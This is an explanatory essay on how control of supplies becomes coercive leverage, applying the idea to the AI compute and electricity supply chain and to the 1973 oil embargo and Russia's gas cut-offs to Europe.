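# Coercion and Supply Disruption: How Exposed Are AI Computing and Its Power Supply?

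## How control over a supply becomes leverage, and what AI computing depends on

Economic coercion means causing or threatening a loss to make another party change its conduct. Governments have done this with oil, gas and shipping routes for decades, and they can now also withhold supplies that artificial intelligence depends on. AI systems run on compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centres that train and operate them. Compute needs electricity, cables and materials that often come from a handful of firms or countries. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs the most compute.

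### Coercion, denial and plain disruption

Coercion ties the loss of a supply to a demand, as when a landlord turns off the heating until a tenant drops a complaint. The supply returns if the target gives in. Denial comes with no demand, so the target can't recover the supply by promising anything, as when a baker buys up all the yeast in town so that a newcomer cannot open a shop. Supply disruption, in the broad sense, is any loss of a supply, whatever the cause, so it includes coercion and denial. A burst water main is a plain disruption because nobody intended it and there is no one to bargain with. The water returns when the pipe is mended.

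In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) further divides coercion into deterrence (keeping a government from crossing a line) and compellence (making it reverse something it already does). He also points out that coercion and denial call for opposite tactics. To deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Washington should let China grow more dependent on American technology and keep the option of cutting it off. To weaken China's forces before a war, it should cut off the technology now, which leaves it little to threaten with later.

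In practice the line blurs because officials mix motives, and Fishman complains that American policymakers rarely say which aim they have. The most useful sign for an outsider is whether the party withholding the supply has named a condition for resuming it.

### Why dependence gives power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade creates leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade benefits both sides, but seldom equally. Suppose a large country buys half of a small neighbour's exports, and those goods make up two per cent of the large country's imports. Both would lose if the trade stopped, but only the large country can convincingly threaten to stop it. This mutual dependence, in which one side would lose much more than the other, is called asymmetric interdependence. Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which a country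 uses trade to build up reserves and shift its purchases towards reliable partners, making itself harder to threaten. A column on interest.co.nz links this effect to today's stockpiling of rare earths.

Economic size is a poor guide to which country has more leverage over the other. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions against modern trade data and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

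Import shares can mislead too. Keohane and Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (2012) distinguishes sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it has changed its policies, from vulnerability, the harm it still suffers after it has adapted as well as it can. Two countries may each import 35 per cent of their oil and feel the same shock when the price jumps. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other has none, only the second will be badly placed a few years later. In their example from the 1970s, Soviet grain purchases drove up American food prices, so the United States was sensitive. But the United States had the leverage, because it could do without the sales by storing grain or giving more of it away as aid, whereas the Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat.

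Leverage does not guarantee a result. The weaker party often cares more about the dispute and will endure more pain, and it may be more united at home. Keohane and Nye cite the American failure to coerce North Vietnam. The weaker party may also respond with force, as Japan did when it attacked Pearl Harbor after the United States exploited Japan's dependence with an embargo in 1940–41.

### Hubs, and the two things a state can do with them

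Most of this reasoning concerns pairs of countries, but *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks. Keohane and Nye had expected global networks to become less lopsided as new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman argue that the lopsidedness lasts and often grows. A bank gains most by joining the messaging system that other banks already use. Each bank that joins makes the system more attractive to the next, and any rival has to persuade many banks to move together. Banks send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels whose founders wanted cheaper transactions and did not intend to create a weapon. It grew from about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

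A state with authority over such a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the outcome as a bargaining advantage. That definition fits coercion well, but a state can equally use the hub to deny others access without bargaining.

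Having a hub on its territory gives a state leverage only if it also has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could spy on internet traffic on a huge scale because so much of it ran through American companies, but that it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off. They add that markets with many suppliers and no hub, such as oil, have no single point of control. Each time a state uses a hub as leverage, it also gives the hub's other users a reason to build a way around it. In a later essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell describes a world in which other powers have chokepoints of their own.

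A chokepoint here means a place, firm or product through which most of a supply passes and which is hard to replace quickly. Fishman adds that whoever controls it must be able to hurt the target without much self-harm. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and American shelves emptied when Beijing kept masks back for its own population. But American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so China's dominance was not a chokepoint. American control over Canada's main export market fails Fishman's condition. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere, but American refineries and power grids need Canadian supplies, and in Fishman's account Washington exempted most Canadian goods from its own 25 per cent tariff.

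### Buffer time

How long a target can hold out depends partly on what it has in store. The buffer time is

T = S / (U − R)

where S is the stock, U is daily use after savings and R is the daily supply that still arrives. The bottom of the fraction is the daily shortfall. Take a country that uses 100 units of gas a day and loses 40 of them when a supplier stops delivering. It still receives 60, so it must draw 40 a day from storage, and 2,000 units in storage last 2,000 / 40 = 50 days.

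Savings lengthen that time more than proportionally, because each unit saved reduces the shortfall by a full unit. If households and factories cut their use by a tenth, to 90 units, the shortfall drops from 40 to 30 and the same storage lasts about 67 days. If they cut it to 80 units, the storage lasts 100 days. Once savings and other suppliers cover the whole shortfall, the country stops drawing on its storage.

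The result is usually optimistic. It assumes that the country can take gas out of storage as fast as it needs to. If the site can release only 30 units a day, customers go short from the first day, however full the tanks are. It also assumes a steady shortfall, but cold weather alone can change the size of the shortfall. A government that does not know when deliveries will resume will probably start rationing well before day fifty. The important comparison is between T and the time a replacement takes to arrive.

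### The chain behind a frontier AI service

The supply chain for AI computing begins with materials. Chipmakers and the builders of their machines need refined metals such as gallium, germanium and the rare earths, a group of elements used in magnets and polishing compounds. China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, by Fishman's figures, and its government can withhold them by refusing export licences. A new rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start producing. Chip factories also use gases such as helium, which a few countries extract along with natural gas. Those countries could refuse to sell it, but an accident at a gas plant or a blocked shipping lane could also cut the supply without anyone intending to disrupt chipmaking.

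The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026). To make them, it needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns and are built only by the Dutch firm ASML. TSMC can turn away a customer, and Taiwan's government can forbid it to deliver. The Dutch government can stop ASML's exports, but the effect is slow because a factory keeps the machines it already has and mainly loses access to new ones, spare parts and servicing. A blockade of Taiwan or a severe earthquake there would halt deliveries to everyone.

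The finished AI chips go into servers. One American designer, Nvidia, accounts for more than 85 per cent of the market by Fishman's count. Nvidia can choose its customers, but the United States government can overrule it through export controls, which are laws or orders requiring official permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign users. The buffer formula fits this step badly because a buyer who can get no more chips still has the old ones, whereas stored gas is used up. The buyer can't add new chips, however, and falls further behind each year that competitors install newer hardware.

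The servers also have to be housed in a data centre. The host state, where the data centre stands, can refuse a permit, order a shutdown or seize the site. Ereli notes that several oil-rich states have quickly offered to be hosts because they have cheap energy, which gives them some control over machines they could not have made. The company that runs the data centre can cut off its customers' access. An enemy with no legal authority over the site can damage it with missiles or drones.

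Electricity is the input with the least slack. Batteries can run a data centre for minutes, and diesel generators can run it for as long as fuel keeps arriving. The utility, the grid operator and the regulator can each refuse or limit a connection. Ireland's energy regulator, for example, adopted a special connection policy for data centres because their demand was growing so fast that it affected the security of the electricity system (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). The grid in turn depends on the countries that sell it fuel and on any transit state, meaning a country the fuel must pass through. Some operators generate power on site, known as behind-the-meter power, which frees them from the grid but makes them dependent on a pipeline if the generators burn gas.

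Network cables link the data centre to its users. Farrell and Newman cite a 2013 estimate that 97 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic ran over roughly 300 undersea cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of these cables near Egypt, shutting down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. A ship could also be used to cut a cable deliberately. States where cables come ashore can block or tap traffic, and American intelligence has collected data at landing stations.

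Cloud operators rent out computing power. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together hold more than 70 per cent of the world market, Fishman writes, and all four are subject to American law. An operator can also act on its own initiative, and Marciniak lists terms of service and account suspension among the decisions that customers can hardly negotiate. A cut-off can take effect within minutes, without any shipment being stopped. Leaving in advance is hard. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, report that Amazon and Microsoft take about 70 to 80 per cent of cloud infrastructure revenue in the United Kingdom and that fewer than one per cent of customers switch provider in a year.

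Ereli calls compute "almost a textbook case" of both of Farrell and Newman's effects. That seems right for the ability to cut off supply, but the ability to monitor users varies widely along the supply chain. A cloud operator sees who its customers are and how much computing they use each day, while a chipmaker learns far less about how buyers use its chips after the sale.

The top layer is the model, whose developer can close an account or withdraw from a country, by choice or because a government orders it to. Sim and colleagues count 40 leading models from the United States by 2025, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe. Customers have some protection, because software now lets them swap one model for another with little work, and a developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download. But a downloaded model still needs chips and power, and Marciniak warns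 that rival models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. A firm with contracts for three models could therefore lose access to all three at once.

### Four questions for any cut-off

Three questions help in assessing leverage over a supply, whether it is gas or a cloud account. The first is who can cut it off, which may be a government, a company under that government's jurisdiction, or an armed force within range. The answer usually shows whom the target would have to persuade. The second is how fast users would feel the loss. The buffer formula gives an estimate for anything that people can store, but users feel the loss of a service that can't be stored immediately. The third is what can replace the supply, how soon, and at what price.

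The last and hardest question is what the pressure achieved. Coercion succeeds if the target does what the other side demanded. Denial can succeed without changing the target's conduct, provided the target goes without the capability for long enough to matter. An accident has no aim, though someone may still profit from it. A concession soon after a cut-off does not prove that the cut-off caused it, because governments also give way for other reasons, and few will admit that they gave in to a threat.

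## The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74

In October 1973 the Arab oil producers cut their output, refused to sell to certain countries and publicly demanded that Israel leave the land it had occupied in 1967, which makes this a clear case of attempted coercion. Most scholars think the embargo failed politically. Economists still disagree about how much of the turmoil in the oil market the producers caused.

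### From the October war to the end of the embargo

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover territory they had lost in the Six-Day War of 1967. Within days the Soviet Union was flying weapons to the Arab side and the United States was flying them to Israel. On 16 October the Persian Gulf oil states, including Iran, raised the price of their oil by about 70 per cent without the consent of the Western oil companies, which they had been negotiating with for months.

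The next day the Arab producers acted without Iran. They met as the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries (OAPEC), a separate body from OPEC, which also includes non-Arab exporters. Time reported that ten Arab countries would cut output each month by at least 5 per cent from the month before, until Israel had withdrawn and the Palestinians had regained their legal rights. Saudi Arabia at first resisted going further, but after President Nixon asked Congress on 19 October for 2.2 billion dollars in aid to Israel, King Faisal stopped all Saudi oil shipments to the United States.

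Other Arab producers joined him, and they extended the embargo to the Netherlands. According to *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004), the Dutch government had openly sided with Israel and secretly sent it ammunition and spare parts. Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa came under the embargo in November.

The production cut reached 25 per cent of September's output in early November. The ministers planned to cut another 5 per cent in January, but on 25 December they dropped that plan and eased the existing cut to 15 per cent. A week later the Gulf states doubled the price again. According to ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, the price of oil had risen from around 3 dollars a barrel to nearly 12. The Arab ministers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974 and on the Netherlands in July.

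### Why the oil still reached its targets

An embargo on one country works poorly when many sellers supply the same product and ships can change course. Suppose Arab producers send ten tankers a month to the Netherlands and Iran sends ten to Britain. If the Arab producers refuse to supply the Dutch, the oil companies can send the Iranian tankers to the Netherlands and the Arab ones to Britain. Both countries still get ten tankers a month, and the only loss is some extra sailing.

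In November 1973 Shell and BP similarly redirected Iranian and Nigerian oil from Britain to Rotterdam. The British government, which the Arab producers treated as friendly, pressed both companies to deliver Britain's full supply, but the companies insisted on sharing the shortage evenly. A London newspaper complained, "The Dutch are getting British oil." Some embargoed oil may also have reached Rotterdam directly, because several Arab governments apparently were not interested in checking where the tankers went. Hellema and colleagues note that some Libyan and Saudi oil also reached the United States despite the embargo.

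The Arab ministers knew about the problem. Their December communiqué (OAPEC, 1973) offered friendly countries extra oil on condition that they did not divert it or use it to replace non-Arab oil. Enforcing that condition would have required tracing the trade of every friendly importer.

The Dutch government prepared for a much larger shortfall than occurred. It banned Sunday driving from 4 November and rationed petrol for three weeks in January, when it expected deliveries to fall to 70 per cent of the previous year's. Deliveries instead stayed at 80 to 85 per cent from January through March. Consumption had fallen by about as much, and crude oil stocks remained above the previous year's level throughout the embargo. In terms of the buffer formula, the Netherlands had almost no shortfall to cover, so it hardly drew on its reserves.

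The cuts also took weeks to affect deliveries to Europe. A tanker from the Gulf needed about a month to reach Rotterdam, because the Suez Canal had been shut since 1967 and ships had to go around Africa. Dutch officials could not tell until the third week of November whether deliveries had dropped. As late as 21 December, the CIA (1973) judged that the shortfall had not yet severely affected Western Europe, though it expected most countries there to be hit hard by the end of winter if the cuts continued.

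### The embargo, the production cuts and the price

Rerouting cannot make up for a cut in production, which leaves less oil worldwide and makes buyers everywhere bid against one another for the rest. In 1973 the embargo and the production cuts overlapped. *The Current State of the Arab Oil Embargo* (CIA, 1973) reports that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait reached the 25 per cent cut by combining an earlier general reduction of 10 per cent with the oil they had refused to ship to the United States and the Netherlands. They did not sell that oil to anyone else, so for these two producers the embargo was in effect a further production cut.

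The economist James Hamilton estimates that Arab output fell by 4.4 million barrels a day between September and November 1973, equal to 7.5 per cent of world production. Other producers made up only a small part of the loss. A loss of that size can raise prices sharply, because people can't quickly replace their cars and boilers. If a 10 per cent price rise cuts oil use by only 1 per cent, a 5 per cent loss of supply will raise the price by at least half.

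The MIT economist M. A. Adelman thought that the embargo itself did nothing. In July 1973 he had predicted that diversion would cancel out any embargo, and in "The Real Oil Problem" (*Regulation*, 2004) he claimed that events had proved him right. The United States, the main target, fared slightly worse on oil supply than Japan and slightly better than Western Europe, and he suspected that those differences were statistical accidents. He called the output cuts "real though small" and blamed panic buying for the size of the price spike. He thought the price stayed high because a cartel of exporters kept restricting output long after the embargo ended.

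Other economists attribute less of the rise in oil prices to the exporters. Barsky and Kilian, whose argument Hamilton summarises, point out that Arab producers had discussed an embargo before the war and that conditions already favoured higher oil prices. The dollar had lost value, interest rates were below inflation, and American oil production had peaked. Between August 1971 and August 1973, American producer prices rose 42 per cent for lumber but only 10 per cent for crude oil. Kilian adds that Saudi and Kuwaiti output was unusually high in September 1973, so measuring the cut from that month exaggerates it. Joel Darmstadter (2014), of the research institute Resources for the Future, calls the evidence that suppliers engineered production cuts "tenuous".

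That seems too sceptical. The producers announced their cuts in advance, and output then fell. Hamilton accepts that economic pressures were very important, but he asks why, if they were the whole cause, only Arab producers cut output. He also observes that the most militant Arab states led the campaign, including some that had no oil to sell. The war and the Arab response to it probably explain the timing and size of the cuts. They do not explain why the price stayed high after the ministers reversed the cuts, and Adelman's cartel explains that better. Prices had also jumped in the crises of 1956 and 1967, but they soon fell back.

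The queues at American petrol stations are weak evidence of the embargo's power. Nixon had imposed price controls in 1971, and by June 1973, four months before the war, more than 1,000 stations had closed for lack of petrol. The controls kept the price from rising enough to ration the fuel, so drivers queued for it. Hamilton cites an estimate by Frech and Lee that waiting added 12 per cent to the cost of petrol for city drivers in December 1973 and 50 per cent in March 1974, and 24 and 84 per cent for rural drivers.

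### The failed embargo of 1967

Arab producers had tried an oil embargo six years earlier. On 6 June 1967, the second day of the Six-Day War, Iraq stopped selling oil to the United States and Britain. Kuwait, Algeria and Bahrain followed, while Syria halted all its exports. The producers never agreed on whom to punish, and some did not want the embargo to work. The ruler of Kuwait suggested to the American ambassador that the companies alter their shipping papers. Oil companies pooled information and tankers through an advisory board that Washington supported, and moved oil from countries that Arab producers still supplied to those under embargo. On 1 September an Arab summit in Khartoum let the producers resume exports in return for annual aid to Egypt and Jordan.

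Oil could be rerouted in both crises, but the United States had spare capacity only in the first. In the 1960s the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated the state's oil wells, held output below what the wells could produce, so Texas could pump more in an emergency. The commission lifted its limits in 1972 because demand had caught up, and Texas output then declined as the fields aged. When the Arab producers cut output in 1973, the United States had no idle wells to open. Most of the remaining spare capacity was in the Middle East, and much of it belonged to the countries making the cut.

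### What the producers gained

Only Israel could meet the producers' main demand, but they sold Israel no oil, so they could only press other governments to press Israel. At a summit in Algiers in November 1973, Arab leaders decided to lift the embargo on any country that committed to supporting the Arab cause, according to the text in Palquest's *Sixth Arab Summit*. This let them reward governments one at a time.

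On 6 November 1973 the nine members of the European Community, including the Netherlands, responded to the embargo by jointly calling for an end to Israel's territorial occupation. Belgium, Italy and West Germany later went further on their own. The West German foreign minister, Walter Scheel, wrote to the Saudi and Algerian ministers in support of terms that included a return to the pre-1967 borders. In December OAPEC exempted Belgium from the supply cut and allowed oil bound for Belgium to pass through Dutch territory.

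The Dutch foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, turned down a similar statement his officials had drafted in March 1974. He expected it to bring further demands and chose the option the officials had labelled "sweating it out". Rerouting had limited the harm that refusal could do, since deliveries were by then recovering.

Japan faced a harsher demand when an Arab oil minister said on 19 November that it would have to break relations with Israel to escape the cuts (Reuters, *Arab oil countries say Japan must break relations with Israel*, 1973). Japan kept its relations with Israel but shifted its stated policy towards the Arab position and sent its deputy prime minister to visit Arab governments. OAPEC exempted it completely from the cuts on 25 December.

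The United States kept arming Israel and did not demand a full Israeli withdrawal. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger threatened countermeasures in November, and American officials discussed seizing Arab oil fields, which the Saudis threatened to burn if troops came. But Kissinger brokered an Israeli pull-back from part of the Sinai by 18 January 1974. According to the U.S. State Department, the promise of a settlement between Israel and Syria was then enough to end the embargo. In May, Israel agreed to a limited withdrawal on the Golan Heights, which it had taken from Syria in 1967.

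It is hard to say how much of that diplomacy the embargo caused. Kissinger had other reasons to hurry, including a trapped Egyptian army and a Soviet threat to intervene. Saudi Arabia had reason to settle for less, because inflation was eroding the billions of dollars it held in Western banks. In Resources' *Forty Years Later*, a shorter companion to his 2014 paper, Darmstadter finds no evidence that the embargo achieved its purpose. That is fair if the purpose was Israeli withdrawal from all the occupied land, but it overlooks the change in what European and Japanese governments were willing to say. The largest material gain came from the higher oil price, which also benefited exporters such as Iran that had stayed out of the embargo and increased production.

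### The International Energy Agency and the 90-day rule

The importing countries had mostly looked after themselves during the crisis. Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo* recounts that Kissinger thought it absurd that producers could form a cartel while consumers could not, and that he proposed a permanent organisation. Sixteen industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974. France, which had obstructed the American plans, stayed out until 1992.

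The founding treaty included a plan for sharing oil, which Shell had urged governments to adopt before the crisis. If the group as a whole, or any single member, lost more than 7 per cent of its normal supply, members would cut consumption, draw on their stocks and share the remaining oil. The single-member clause covered a country in the Netherlands' position. Members have never had to use the full sharing scheme.

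They have relied on stocks instead. Each member must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of its average net imports over the previous year. The treaty first required 60 days, and members moved to 90 by 1980. The government can own the oil, as the United States does with its Strategic Petroleum Reserve, or require companies to hold it. Net exporters have no such duty.

An oil stock equal to 90 days of imports lasts 90 days if all imports stop. If a country loses a quarter of its imports, the same stock lasts 360 days, provided that domestic production holds up.

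In a coordinated release, the agency's staff estimate how much oil the market has lost, and the member governments agree on a total. Each country usually contributes in proportion to its share of the group's oil consumption. A government can contribute by selling oil from its reserve, letting companies hold less oil than the law normally requires, or taking other steps such as reducing demand.

Governments release oil reserves together because oil can be rerouted. Oil from one country's reserve lowers the price for everyone, including countries that released nothing, so a government acting alone bears the whole cost for a small part of the benefit. The International Energy Agency, which some now propose to copy for AI, spreads the cost among its members. In 2011, when civil war had cut off most of Libya's oil exports, they agreed to release 60 million barrels over 30 days, or 2 million a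 day. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the largest oil supply disruption on record, removed far more than that.

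## Russia's gas cut-offs to Ukraine and Europe

Oil still reached the Netherlands in 1973 because tankers can change course. Most of the natural gas Russia sold to Europe travelled by pipeline, which can't be rerouted in the same way. Russia cut deliveries on a large scale in January 2006, January 2009 and again in 2021–22, when it lost most of its European market.

### Why a pipeline ties buyer and seller together

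A long gas pipeline costs billions to build and serves only the places along its route. European utilities signed contracts of 20 years or more with Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas exporter, to make that investment safe. Buyers usually had to pay for a minimum volume each year even if they took less. The main alternative is liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. The exporter needs a liquefaction plant and the importer needs a terminal, and Germany had no terminal when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

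Gas users can't switch fuels quickly, because a boiler or glass furnace built for gas must be converted before it can burn anything else. German demand is about three times as high in winter as in summer, so a cut hurts within days in January but may go almost unnoticed in May.

The exporter also depends on its customer, but a cut-off hurts it more slowly. A customer cut off in winter soon runs short of heat, while the exporter can do without the lost income for a while. Over several years, the customer can build import terminals and insulate houses, leaving the exporter with a pipeline that cannot supply other buyers.

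### January 2006 and January 2009

In 2005 Ukraine paid Gazprom about 50 dollars per thousand cubic metres of gas, far below the European price. Gazprom demanded 230 dollars, and when Ukraine refused, it stopped deliveries meant for Ukrainian use on 1 January 2006. The same pipes also carried gas to countries further west. If, for example, Gazprom cut the flow from 130 units a day to 100 and Ukraine kept taking its usual 30, the countries beyond would receive 70 units instead of 100. Hungary, Austria and others soon reported shortfalls. Gazprom restored the flow within four days and accepted an average price of 95 dollars for a blend of Russian gas and cheaper gas from Central Asia.

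Ukraine had leverage over Russia as a transit state. Its pipes carried some 80 per cent of Russia's gas exports to Europe, according to *Russia-Ukraine-Europe gas crisis of January 2009*, so Gazprom could not put pressure on Ukraine without risking supplies to its best customers.

Three years later Russia took that risk. *The Russo-Ukrainian gas dispute of January 2009*, a study from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, recounts that Russia and Ukraine had not agreed on a gas price or a transit fee when their contracts expired on 31 December 2008. Russia cut off Ukraine on 1 January. Deliveries to 16 EU countries and Moldova fell drastically on 6 January and stopped the next day, with each side blaming the other. Gas flowed again on 20 January, after the two countries signed new ten-year contracts. Europe had lost about a third of its daily gas imports, or a fifth of its demand, for two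 weeks.

Countries caught up in the 2009 dispute had less gas in reserve than Ukraine, its target. doc.surf's *2009 Russia Ukraine gas dispute*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, cites a Ukrainian analyst's estimate that storage and domestic production could carry Ukraine for 100 to 110 days. During the two-week cut-off, some people in the Balkans could not heat their homes, and Hungary and Slovakia suffered economic damage.

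Gazprom addressed its demands to Ukraine, so this was not coercion of the EU. The Oxford study found no evidence that Russia meant to use gas as a weapon against European countries, according to a summary under the same title by Elektor, an electronics magazine. Gazprom obtained a contract that tied Ukraine's price to European levels. It also lost almost $2 billion in revenue, according to a Russian newspaper's figure cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *The 18-Day Gas War*. Pirani (2009), in *Der russisch-ukrainische Gaskonflikt 2009*, judged that the dispute had done lasting damage to Russia's reputation as a supplier and to Ukraine's as a transit state.

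### The routes around Ukraine

Pirani thought Russia's resolve to end its transit problem had done more to drive the dispute than the businessmen who profited from the gas trade. To solve that problem, Russia built pipelines that avoided Ukraine. Nord Stream 1, which opened in 2011, ran under the Baltic Sea straight to Germany and could carry 55 billion cubic metres a year. TurkStream, under the Black Sea, followed in 2020. Nord Stream 2 would have doubled the Baltic capacity, but Germany halted its approval two days before the 2022 invasion.

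Ukraine's leverage shrank with each new pipeline that bypassed it. The volume of Russian gas crossing Ukraine fell from more than 110 billion cubic metres in 2008 to about 15 billion in 2024. Ukraine also became harder to threaten in November 2015, when it stopped buying directly from Gazprom and relied on its western neighbours for imports instead.

The EU reacted to the 2009 cut-off with less determination. Its foreign policy chief, Javier Solana, promised to put diversification at the top of the agenda, according to EPRINC's *Gazprom is it time to hit the reset button*. Yet by 2021 Germany was getting more than half of its gas from Russia, much of it through the new Baltic route. That route removed the risk that a dispute in Ukraine would interrupt the gas it carried, but it left Germany more exposed to a Russian decision to cut supply.

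Russian gas kept crossing Ukraine for almost three years after the invasion, and Gazprom kept paying for the transit. The transit ended on 1 January 2025, when the contract expired and Kyiv refused to renew it, to deprive Russia of the income. Kyiv's refusal was closer to denial than to coercion. The EU replaced the small remaining volume, but households in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova that had relied on free Russian gas, lost their heating.

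### From thin deliveries to none, 2021–22

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) traces the last cut-off to the summer of 2021, when Europe's gas stores were filling more slowly than usual. Gazprom controlled several of them, including Germany's largest, at Rehden, which it kept almost empty. It also withheld nearly 20 per cent of its usual pipeline deliveries. The gas price rose from under 20 euros per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to almost 150 in December. Commentators offered technical, commercial and legal explanations, and few politicians saw a threat.

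On 31 March 2022, after the invasion and the Western sanctions, President Putin decreed that Gazprom would accept payment only in roubles, contrary to the contracts. Poland and Bulgaria refused this demand, and Gazprom stopped supplying them. Several larger customers kept their gas by paying into an account at a Russian bank that converted their euros to roubles.

In June Gazprom cut the flow through Nord Stream 1 to 40 per cent of capacity and blamed a turbine that was away for repair. It then cut the flow to about 20 per cent and stopped it completely on 31 August. Throughout, Moscow offered to open Nord Stream 2, which was hard to reconcile with a shortage of turbines. In September Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, tied full deliveries to the lifting of sanctions. By the test of whether a condition was named, this was coercion behind a technical excuse. On 26 September explosions wrecked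 both strands of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two strands of Nord Stream 2, so Russia could no longer offer to reopen the main route.

The price had passed 300 euros in late August. EU governments set aside more than 500 billion euros to shield households and firms from energy costs, according to the think tank Bruegel. Germany alone announced a fund of up to 200 billion.

### How Europe filled the gap

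Moll and colleagues calculate that between July 2022 and March 2023 the EU imported 470 terawatt-hours more LNG and 110 terawatt-hours more non-Russian pipeline gas than its average for the same months in 2019–21. These extra imports replaced only about two thirds of the missing Russian gas. Lower demand covered the rest, with the EU using 630 terawatt-hours less gas, a fall of 18 per cent.

Europe drew some of its extra LNG away from other markets by paying extremely high prices. Asia's LNG imports fell from 1,640 to 1,330 terawatt-hours in 2022, though Moll and colleagues caution that part of the fall may reflect Asia's slow recovery from the pandemic.

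Germany lost supplies equal to 41 per cent of its normal consumption over those nine months. Extra imports, nearly half of them from Norway, replaced about 33 of those 41 percentage points. Consumption also fell by 20 per cent, so the country had gas left over to store. Germany's new LNG terminals, which politicians had praised as decisive, contributed only about 3 points because the first opened in mid-December. Most of the LNG that reached Germany landed in Belgium, the Netherlands and France and arrived through the European pipeline network, which mattered more to Germany's first winter than anything it could build quickly.

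Industry cut its gas use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. Power stations, which should have been the easiest place to save, barely cut theirs. French nuclear output had slumped and drought had reduced hydropower, so gas plants had to run.

Germany's 2022 gas consumption was 142 terawatt-hours below the level the long-run temperature trend would predict, and milder temperatures explain only 18 terawatt-hours of that gap.

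Germany's relief scheme also preserved the incentive to save gas. Suppose a household used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The government paid a credit equal to 80 per cent of past use times the gap between the market price and 12 cents, which here is 8,000 × 0.13 = 1,040 euros. The household keeps that credit, up to the size of its bill, however little gas it burns, so it still saves 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it doesn't use. A price cap of 12 cents would also have lowered its bill, but would have reduced that saving to 12 cents.

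### The forecasts and what happened

In March 2022 German politicians were arguing over whether Germany should stop buying Russian gas. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated in *What if?* that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5 to 3 per cent of GDP. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemicals company BASF, warned that a gas cut-off could destroy the country's prosperity. Studies financed by unions and business groups predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that he said didn't work.

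The dispute turned on how easily an economy can replace gas. The model that Moll and colleagues use to explain this can be written, if labour, machines and all other inputs stay as they were, as

Y = [α·g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output as a fraction of its normal level, g is the fraction of the usual gas that still arrives, and α is the share of gas in the economy's spending, about 1 per cent in Germany. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily other inputs can take the place of gas. If σ is zero, production follows a fixed recipe, and a fifth less gas means a fifth less output. This is the world the industrialists described.

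If σ is 0.05, which is still very low, the exponent on g becomes −19, and 0.8^(−19) is about 69. The bracket equals 0.01 × 69 + 0.99, or roughly 1.68, and raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973. Output falls by 2.7 per cent instead of 20, because gas is such a small part of total spending that even a little flexibility removes most of the loss. With a spending share of 2 per cent, closer to the figure for oil, the loss is 4.4 per cent.

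Even when a factory has no substitute for gas, the economy can use less of it, mainly by importing products that take a lot of gas to make. BASF, for example, cut ammonia production at its main German site, increased it at plants elsewhere, including in the United States, and bought some ammonia on the world market. Moll and colleagues cite research finding that about 300 products account for some 90 per cent of German industry's gas use, and that most of them are widely traded.

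German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by almost 20 per cent. Production in the rest of industry fell only slightly, and the feared cascade of shortages, in which a lack of glass would stop the bottling of medicine, for example, did not happen.

Moll and Schularick helped write the 2022 forecast they were assessing, and they concede some errors. Their model left out how high energy bills reduce other spending, and a follow-up paper expected power stations to save far more gas than they did. GDP figures don't measure the cost of the cut-off, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas. But they do rule out the worst forecasts, since a 12 per cent loss would imply that the economy would otherwise have grown by about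 12 per cent.

Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecast had held up but pointed out that such models assume governments do not interfere with price signals. A government that capped prices and rationed gas might have done worse with the same shortage.

A more serious doubt is that Germany had five more months to stock up than the forecast assumed. The economist Tom Krebs's *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports* estimated that an embargo in May 2022 would cut output by 3.2 to 8 per cent, and that weaker demand would cut it by a further 2 to 4 per cent. If other imports could easily replace Russian gas, the first range fell to 1.2 to 3 per cent, close to his opponents' estimates. So the two camps disagreed less about how factories would cope than about how much gas would come from elsewhere, and Germany did import a great deal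 from other suppliers.

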